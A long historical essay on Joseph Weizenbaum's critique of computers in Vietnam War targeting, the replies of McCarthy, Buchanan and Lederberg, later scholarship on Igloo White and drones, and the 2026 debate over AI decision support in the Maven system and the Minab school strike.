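McCarthy's best argument answered Weizenbaum's attack on logic. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that when the Defense Department put wrong assumptions into a computer and got wrong answers, the fault lay in the assumptions, and he saw no reason to blame rationality.

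Much of the evidence from Vietnam fits this. In both the Seventh Air Force's supply estimates and the radar strikes that hit the wrong place, people put faulty figures into a sound final calculation. Giving up calculation would not have prevented these errors.

It is less clear that McCarthy's reply covers questions of value. Suppose the Air Force's analysts had known exactly how many trucks each raid destroyed and how many conscripted labourers it killed. They would still have needed a view about how many labourers' deaths a truck was worth. A programmer can enter a number for that, and McCarthy could call a bad number one more wrong assumption. But somebody has to choose the number, in Weizenbaum's sense of choosing, because no calculation can produce it without relying on another judgement of the same kind.

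McCarthy also disputed the claim that a computer could never understand people. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind experience the world very differently from most people, yet develop views surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that a person can do without much of what most people see and hear. It shows less about a computer, because Weizenbaum's claim was about lacking a body, pain and a childhood spent depending on other people, and a deaf and blind child has all of these.

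### An argument about politics

Part of the quarrel was about the war. In his draft, McCarthy had said the book owed much to the "new left", the radical student politics of the 1960s. Weizenbaum compared this with calling an opponent a "commie" and described some of McCarthy's tactics as indecent. McCarthy offered to drop the sentence, but he still objected that Weizenbaum linked logic with American policy in Vietnam and assumed all his readers would call that policy murderous. He said he had raised the subject specifically to defend the Defense Department, because he thought the country had suffered from the estrangement between scientists and the military.

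Weizenbaum considered the Department of Defense bad on the whole, and put the word "Defense" in quotation marks when he wrote about it. McCarthy thought Weizenbaum used the department's name mainly to discredit ideas by association. This criticism was fair in places, since Pentagon funding for speech research does not show that a program for recognising speech is harmful.

McCarthy then challenged Weizenbaum to a debate at MIT. His suggested questions included whether a computer could understand humans and whether the Pentagon's speech research was immoral. He wanted to avoid the question of whether the Defense Department was good or bad, if possible. Leaving it out might have made the discussion calmer, but the debaters would have struggled to examine what computers had done in Vietnam without discussing how the department had used them.

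McCarthy thought that vague moral rules attract people who want to enforce them, and he worried that calling research "obscene" would encourage demands to control what scientists studied. Weizenbaum replied that his book argued against moral experts of any kind, because people do not need experts to tell them what is right. Both worries are reasonable, but neither bears much on whether an officer should trust a computed grade.

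### Buchanan: understand it and be ready to overrule it

Buchanan was more sympathetic, and his reply bears more directly on the war. He reduced the book to three statements. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some experience cannot be put into any language they could use. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that need such understanding.

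He doubted that the opening statement was as simple as it looked. An election treats voters as anonymous and interchangeable, and most people think it should. The same is true of some military rules. The order to keep bombs a fixed distance from any inhabited village protected villagers whom no one at headquarters had met.

In his answer to McCarthy, Weizenbaum also conceded that some psychological distance can be necessary. A surgeon, he wrote, needs it in order to cut, but must remember that the patient is a whole person. A gunship crew watching a truck on a screen might have managed what he asked of the surgeon. It would have been much harder for a pilot under Combat Skyspot, who had a heading and a countdown and might not know whether anyone was below.

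Buchanan's remedy was better management. He argued that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. Programmers, he said, can help by writing programs that show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. He wanted specialists to work out how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its results. In support he quoted Norbert Wiener, the mathematician and founder of cybernetics, who had wanted people and computers each to be left what belonged to them.

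A program that explained its results would have improved the hamlet ratings, because a planner who could see the unrounded scores and the adviser's answers would have known which grades to doubt. But an explanation can only display the information that went in. If an adviser had guessed whether guerrillas visited a hamlet, the program would have reported his guess and reasoned correctly from it. The two Commando Bolt officers on the balcony at Nakhon Phanom understood their prediction well and could cancel any strike, but they could not tell from the prediction whether the people near the trucks were soldiers or forced labourers.

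Buchanan also warned against assuming that the worst human decision-maker is better than the best program. Vietnam offers plenty of support for this warning. Officers who picked places for harassment fire off a map could ignore who lived there even without a computer. Weizenbaum could reply that he was describing what people are capable of, and that a careless officer had failed to use judgement that a computer lacks. That reply is consistent, but the distinction would have made little difference to the villagers, and it means that keeping a person in charge does not by itself protect anyone.

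Weizenbaum never properly replied to Buchanan's review. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that the review was deep enough to need a carefully written answer, but that he would not find the time to write one.

### Lazy delegation

Lederberg accepted Weizenbaum's point about responsibility. He wrote that giving up human responsibility for moral decisions could lead to another holocaust, whether people did it through "lazy delegation to machines" or through deference to abstractions. He rejected much of the rest of the argument. Weizenbaum feared that people who thought of humans as machines would treat them as machines, but Lederberg observed that the most savage tyrannies, including the Nazis, had believed in something uniquely vital about human beings, though they attributed most of it to their own side.

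Lederberg expected that some problems would need programs too complex for their programmers to follow. He thought people should treat such a program as an experiment and judge it by its results, rather than trust it because clever people had designed it.

People come to trust many things they do not understand, including most medicines, by seeing their results. But the Americans in Vietnam and Laos could seldom see the results, so the Air Force could have learned very little this way about whether its targets were the right people.

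Even friendly readers complained about how the book made its case. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory held a seminar with Weizenbaum and a few colleagues, then wrote down the good points that he thought the book made badly. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, found important concerns behind "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against researchers. The historian Sarasin (2022), who reread the book more than forty years later, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. McCarthy had also complained that Weizenbaum followed many of his assertions with their opposites. As a result, readers of the Vietnam examples cannot always tell whether Weizenbaum meant that computers had chosen targets or that officers had let computers guide them.

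### Mumford's machine without a computer

Weizenbaum had an explanation for why the difference might not matter. In his preface he wrote that people had begun to remake the world in the image of the computer long before electronic computers existed. Elsewhere he said that people now pictured bureaucracies and universities as machines that ran themselves.

This is close to the thinking of Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology. Mumford argued that the earliest great machines consisted of people, whom rulers had organised so strictly that each did one small task on command. Weizenbaum named both Mumford and Arendt among the writers whose concerns about science and technology he shared. Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, uses the letters between Weizenbaum and Mumford to argue against the common picture of Weizenbaum as a lone prophet. Weizenbaum had joined an existing debate,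 although few of its other participants could program a computer.

Mumford's idea fits some parts of the war better than Weizenbaum's examples do. Under one rule, for instance, a headquarters could approve an urgent air strike by staying silent on the radio. If responsibility was lost there, it was because officers had divided up the work, and removing the computers would not have restored it.

### Did the computers have to decide anything?

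Weizenbaum's wider argument about responsibility could hold even if his claim that computers chose hamlets were false. It requires only that people acted as if a computer had made the decision, or said afterwards that one had.

| Weizenbaum's example | What the computer did | What the example supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bombed hamlets | From 1970 it calculated grades that influenced strikes | Officers relied on results they could not examine |
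| Cambodia records | It stored false figures that people had entered | Readers trusted a printout, and an admiral could blame a machine |
| The Jason barrier | Nothing; the first version had no central computer | Scientists gave a technical answer to a moral question |
| Speech recognition | Nothing yet; the research was still under way | A sponsor hoped to automate more of a battle |

The hamlet case is the strongest because a belief about the computer could have had real effects. If planners thought a grade was objective because a machine had produced it, they would have given it more weight than an adviser's opinion, and more bombs would have fallen on hamlets just below a cutoff. The computer would have had power over those hamlets because officers believed in it, much as ELIZA had power over people who believed it understood them.

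It is hard to show that this happened, because officers who accepted a grade would have sent in the same target whether or not they had thought about it. The statistics are evidence that grades affected strikes, but not of what the planners believed about the computer. They might have used the letter grades only because those were available.

Whatever Moorer believed, his remark came after the raids, so it could change only whom people blamed, not where the bombs fell. Giving an officer better information or taking away the computer may help if he defers to it, but when an official blames a computer for something that people arranged, the remedy is to find out who arranged it, as the Senate committee did.

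Weizenbaum rejected such excuses from engineers. In the 1985 interview he listed the reasons people gave for working on weapons: technology develops by itself, someone else would do the job, tools are neutral, and nobody can know how others will use them. He called the idea that science advances regardless of human will "profoundly false". He also wanted people to say that computers were involved with killing people instead of saying they were involved with the military.

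Weizenbaum was less careful with Admiral Moorer. By writing that computers chose the hamlets, he unintentionally gave the officers who chose them the same excuse that Moorer used. He wanted those officers to answer for what they had done, so he would have done better to write that they chose the hamlets with a computer's help.

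## How have historians and opponents of autonomous weapons used this history?

Twenty years after Weizenbaum used the Vietnam War as a warning about computers, the historian Paul Edwards used it to explain the Cold War. His chapter *We Defend Every Place* opens in the computer centre at Nakhon Phanom because he thought it showed in miniature how American officials pictured the world as a closed system that they could watch on screens and control from a distance. He calls the language, machines and habits behind this picture "closed-world discourse".

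Edwards compares the sensor network with the Planning Programming Budgeting System, the cost-accounting method that McNamara used to take control of the military budget. Both were closed systems that produced carefully defined results, which he considers partly rhetorical. The Air Force repeatedly announced that it had destroyed trucks, but trucks still reached South Vietnam.

The Air Force's own records support that argument well, but Edwards's description of the equipment is less reliable. He took it from Paul Dickson's 1976 book on the electronic battlefield, two magazine articles and a study of the war by James William Gibson. One of the articles appeared in Armed Forces Journal, where officers liked to show the system off. Edwards seems to have repeated some of the promotional talk he was criticising, including the claim that the centre's computers could release bombs. Correcting his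 description strengthens his argument, because if the computers did less than their admirers said, even more of the closed world existed only in words.

Edwards never says that a computer picked the trucks. In the air war over North Vietnam, he says, officials in Washington specified the targets, the acceptable weather and even the pilots' qualifications. According to Gregory's *Lines of descent*, officials reduced each target's folder to a single sheet before it reached the White House, with columns for military advantage, risk to the aircrew, estimated civilian casualties, and danger to Soviet or Chinese advisers. President Johnson's advisers graded the targets before his Tuesday lunch, and he made the choice. This procedure was as abstract as anything at Nakhon Phanom, but nobody could have blamed a computer for the result because people made the decisions.

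### War as a factory

In *The Perfect War*, first published in 1986, Gibson (2000) describes a war run like a production line. He calls the people in charge "war-managers" and traces their outlook to the Second World War, when government contracts bound science, big business and the armed forces together. McNamara had followed that path, using statistics to organise bomber flights as a business professor before helping to run Ford and then the Pentagon.

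Gibson argues that such people ranked societies by their machines. They could see that a truck carried more than a bicycle, but they couldn't explain why thousands of peasants had walked loaded bicycles through the mountains to help defeat the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He also argues that military organisations had no interest in estimating civilian deaths because the estimates would have made them look less efficient. The Air Force's figures for Laos fit this argument, since its formula for people killed on the trail left civilians out.

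His evidence includes economic history, the military's statistics and the writings of officials such as Kissinger. He blames the managers rather than their machines. Gregory quotes him as saying of the sensor network that war at this point "turns completely into representation", because the men calling in an attack saw only a trace on a screen. This describes the Commando Bolt team well, but not the gunship crews, who nearly always had a picture of the truck before they fired.

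The managers also disagreed among themselves more than Gibson suggests. The Pentagon's own systems analysts, who used the methods McNamara had promoted, raised some of the sharpest doubts about the Air Force's body counts.

### A forerunner of networked forces

Deitchman, who helped design the barrier, judged it more favorably. He later considered it only a partial success, but thought it had affected the course of the war and anticipated important features of today's American forces. He knew the project firsthand, but as one of its designers he was also naturally biased in its favor.

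*A Linha McNamara e a Prefiguração da Guerra Centrada em Rede* (Spido, 2019), a Brazilian undergraduate thesis, develops the same idea. Network-centric warfare, a doctrine that American officers promoted in the 1990s, connects sensors, commanders and weapons by computer so that forces can act faster than their enemy. Spido argues that the doctrine grew out of experience in war as well as the digital revolution that its supporters credited. That experience began with the sensors on the trail and continued with aircraft such as the E-8 JSTARS, whose radar followed vehicles on the ground.

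Showing that two systems are alike is easier than showing that one led to the other. Spido, citing Deitchman, treats a direct link between finding a target and hitting it as central to networked war. The network in Laos mostly lacked that link, as Deitchman complained in 1968, though Commando Bolt came closer. The argument also concerns how fast information travelled and does not require a computer to have chosen anything.

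### From sensors to drones

The geographer Derek Gregory traces the drone wars over Afghanistan and Pakistan to three things the Americans used separately in Indochina: unarmed reconnaissance drones, which they flew over North Vietnam from October 1964; slow, light aircraft, whose pilots watched the same villages in the South day after day; and the sensor network. Predator and Reaper drones later combined the three and added live video, so a crew in Nevada could follow one person for hours. Gregory draws on pilots' memoirs, official histories and journalism.

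His shorter openDemocracy essay, *The American way of bombing?*, emphasizes the word "signature". In the 1970s a "target signature" was the pattern a target produced on the sensors. From 2008 the CIA had authority to kill "signature targets", unnamed people whose way of life looked suspicious.

The light-aircraft pilots seem a closer precedent than the sensors for the way the CIA's analysts later judged people by their routine. One pilot recalled knowing how many villagers ought to be in the rice fields. Too many might mean visitors, and too few might mean that the Viet Cong were recruiting or that the villagers expected trouble. He made these judgments without a computer.

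In Gregory's account, officers at Nakhon Phanom chose where and when to attack, so he does not say that machines decided. He also warns that critics of drones, like their supporters, can become so fascinated by the technology that they ignore the politics around it.

Steve Lukasik, deputy director and then director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency between 1967 and 1974, provides more direct evidence of a link. He told Gizmodo in 2015 that the network's weakness was its reliance on cheap ground sensors, which someone had to maintain, and on aircraft that had to relay their signals day and night. His agency concluded that it would be easier to put good sensors on remotely piloted aircraft.

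The French philosopher Chamayou leaves the sensor network out of his account in *How Drones Turned American Wars Into Manhunts and Humans Into Prey*. He writes that the Americans scrapped their reconnaissance drones after Vietnam, while Israel kept developing drones and used them as decoys against Egyptian missiles in 1973. The United States returned to drones in the 1980s and first fired a missile from a Predator in a test in February 2001. He also reports that some officers saw Vietnam as a warning, fearing that the manhunts planned after the attacks of September 2001 would become another Phoenix programme. Chamayou objects to people hunting other people by remote control, rather than to machines choosing the victims.

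A Utrecht University website's review of his book opens with a passage from *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)*, a 1973 essay by the activist group New England Action Research, published by Science for the People. The passage says that in remote war one side loses people and the other loses toys, "and toys don't die". The group expected that one pilot with a computer's help would soon direct five aircraft at once, and that small drones would hunt guerrillas at treetop height. It also expected war to become so cheap, and so safe for Americans, that Congress could no longer restrain it.

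The timing was badly wrong, since by the late 1970s the United States had almost given up on military drones. The worry about wars that voters hardly notice has held up better. Opponents of drones can fairly quote the essay, but it is less useful as an argument against autonomous weapons, because in its scenario a human operator still finds the target on a television screen and presses the button.

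### Errors that have spread

The most important popular error is the belief that the network bombed by itself. An officer first had to decide that the sensors' signals meant trucks, and the airborne command post often ignored his report. Shelf Awareness' 2015 review of *Kill Chain*, a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, nevertheless describes the sensors as "triggering airstrikes" whenever they detected the North Vietnamese army.

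The mistake may have grown as writers passed the story on. In 1973 Science for the People reported that a pilot entered the coordinates and "a computer automatically steers the plane and drops the bombs". This apparently referred to a computer on the aircraft, and was close to what happened on a LORAN F-4. Edwards placed the computer in Thailand. Gregory made a smaller mistake. His shorter essay says that the centre's coordinates "were transmitted" to aircraft, and his longer one adds the word "automatically", but a controller radioed them.

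Writers also disagree about how long an attack took. Edwards says no more than five minutes passed between the first signal and the explosion, while Gregory says the bombs exploded about twenty minutes after the officers sent the coordinates. Both cite the same two pages of Gibson, although Edwards also used other sources.

Gizmodo is more accurate than most about who decided to strike. It quotes Gatlin's 1968 report, in which an officer's report may lead to a strike "if confirmed". But it describes the network as a fence between North and South Vietnam, when most of it lay in Laos. It also gives the Air Force's claim as 75,000 trucks, when the actual claim was about 46,000.

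Edwards and Shelf Awareness both suggest that decoys drew huge numbers of bombs onto empty jungle. The North Vietnamese certainly used decoys, but there seems to be no count of the bombs that decoys attracted. Their effect was limited because aircrews found most of their trucks without the sensors. A recording of an engine could bring a gunship to the wrong road, but the crew would then have looked for a truck and found none.

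### Iran, 2026

Writers on artificial intelligence returned to this history after the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence, identifies possible targets and matches them with weapons. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. Because Palantir sells the system, his claim should be treated with at least as much caution as Westmoreland's 1969 forecast.

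On the first morning, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them pupils. Journalists soon asked whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, which worked with Maven, had selected the school. As Longreads (2026) summarises it, Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* argues that this question hides the real problem. In Baker's account, the school was on a target list because a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classed the building as a military facility. Maven processed the list, and Claude was a late addition that summarised documents and answered questions.

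In an article published by Georgia Tech (2026), Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer who studies military technology, gives Claude a larger role, writing that it helped planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. But he too thinks a failure of intelligence could explain the strike. The difference is hard to settle because, as Bateman and Manson (2026) point out in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the public still does not know which decisions the military has automated.

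Baker and Lindsay both treat Igloo White as a forerunner of Maven. Lindsay separates automated weapons, which can select or attack some targets by themselves, from decision support systems, which give people information and plans. He places the sensor network among the forerunners of decision support, and the evidence from Laos supports this. For opponents of autonomous weapons, the mines that aircraft scattered on the trails are a better precedent from the same war, because they killed with no further decision by anyone.

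### How close is the parallel?

Maven automates more of an attack than anything at Nakhon Phanom did. Baker pieced together his description from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, so it may be incomplete:

| Step | Commando Bolt | Maven, as Baker describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors registered tremors and sounds | Software finds objects in satellite images, drone footage and radar data |
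| Identify | Officers and listeners judged what the signals meant | Software states how confident it is, and an operator makes the detection official with three clicks |
| Choose | Two officers picked the convoy, the place and the time | Software ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and an officer selects from the list |
| Authorise | The same officers called the strike, under permission the ambassador had given in advance | An officer approves, or the system moves the target straight to execution, depending on who is using it |

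The biggest change is that Maven's software works with pictures rather than tremors and can suggest what an object is. This gives operators more to look at, but they may also defer more to the software.

Baker mainly compares the speed of targeting. In army exercises, twenty soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each soldier. Under Commando Bolt, jets made about ten attacks a night in the 1969–70 season, and the two officers usually had several minutes to consider each one.

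Speed alone does not explain Minab, though. Baker writes that at a thousand decisions an hour nobody was going to search for the school online, but that figure was a goal from an exercise. He also quotes a former defence official as saying that the building had been on a target list for years. Somebody therefore had time to check it before the war began. The pace may have removed the last chance to catch an existing error.

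Baker has better evidence that slowness can be useful. He cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre during the 2003 invasion. When British officers led the shift, the staff reconsidered risks before approving attacks and had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. The British also worked under stricter rules, which may explain some of the difference. The clearance calls that frustrated artillery officers in Vietnam could be useful in the same way.

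A second parallel is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Lindsay says the worry is old and mentions that decoys often misled Igloo White. This is a weak example, because a good decoy can fool a sceptical officer too, and Gatlin found the officers at Nakhon Phanom too hesitant, if anything. The letter grades given to hamlets are a better precedent, since planners had no way to examine the grades they acted on.

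People can also defer to a file that no computer has analysed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Baker, drawing on Lindsay's research, writes that CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav supply agency and estimated its position from outdated maps. Each review of the target relied on the one before, so a single error looked like several confirmations. A similar error occurred in 1967, when a Combat Skyspot radar site checked its coordinates with the office that had the wrong ones, then sent two aircraft to bomb the town of Ben Tre.

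The database entry for the Minab school also worked rather like the boundary of a free-fire zone. Once an official had classed the building as military, people who later handled the target had less reason to ask who was inside. According to Gregory, Westmoreland received authority in August 1965 to order strikes in five "free bomb zones", and held that anyone who stayed in one had to be an enemy. A zone put everyone in a large area at risk, while the entry covered one building and would have been much easier to check.

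Rules like these can matter more than the software. Lindsay thinks that Israel's loose rules on when its forces could attack probably contributed more to civilian deaths in Gaza than Lavender, the Israeli targeting system that many people have blamed. The rules for free-fire zones in Vietnam probably also mattered more than the software.

The CIA, the embassy and Senate staff all disputed the sensor network's truck counts, so Baker goes too far when he writes that the network's own output was the only measure of its performance and that no outsider had standing to challenge it. But the critics had no way to find the wrecks, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" must have taken them. Outsiders were much better placed to check the results in 2026. The school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings, and the world knew about the deaths within days. In Laos, a similar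 mistake might have been recorded as a successful strike.

### What counts as human judgement

Lindsay concludes that AI makes people more important in war, because people must decide what software should predict and how to use its predictions. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) similarly argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran, although AI had changed how it worked.

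Lindsay's own earlier research makes this less reassuring. Baker reports that Lindsay studied special operations targeting in Iraq and found that once staff had put a target on a slide, the assumptions behind it became hard to question. As people put more work into a file, they became less inclined to ask whether they had the right man. People made the judgements throughout, but the process discouraged them from changing their minds.

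The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack, and it covers weapons rather than software that recommends targets. The two officers on the balcony at Nakhon Phanom would have easily met that standard because they chose each strike themselves, even though they could not see who was on the road.

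Baker thinks that the word "decision" has become ambiguous. In military software it can mean a target that the system has scored and forwarded, whereas it used to mean a choice that someone could answer for. Weizenbaum drew a similar line between deciding and choosing, but then wrote as though computers had chosen the hamlets. Baker is more careful, writing that somebody decided to treat deliberation as delay, that somebody decided to start the war, and that calling the result an AI problem gives those people "a place to hide".
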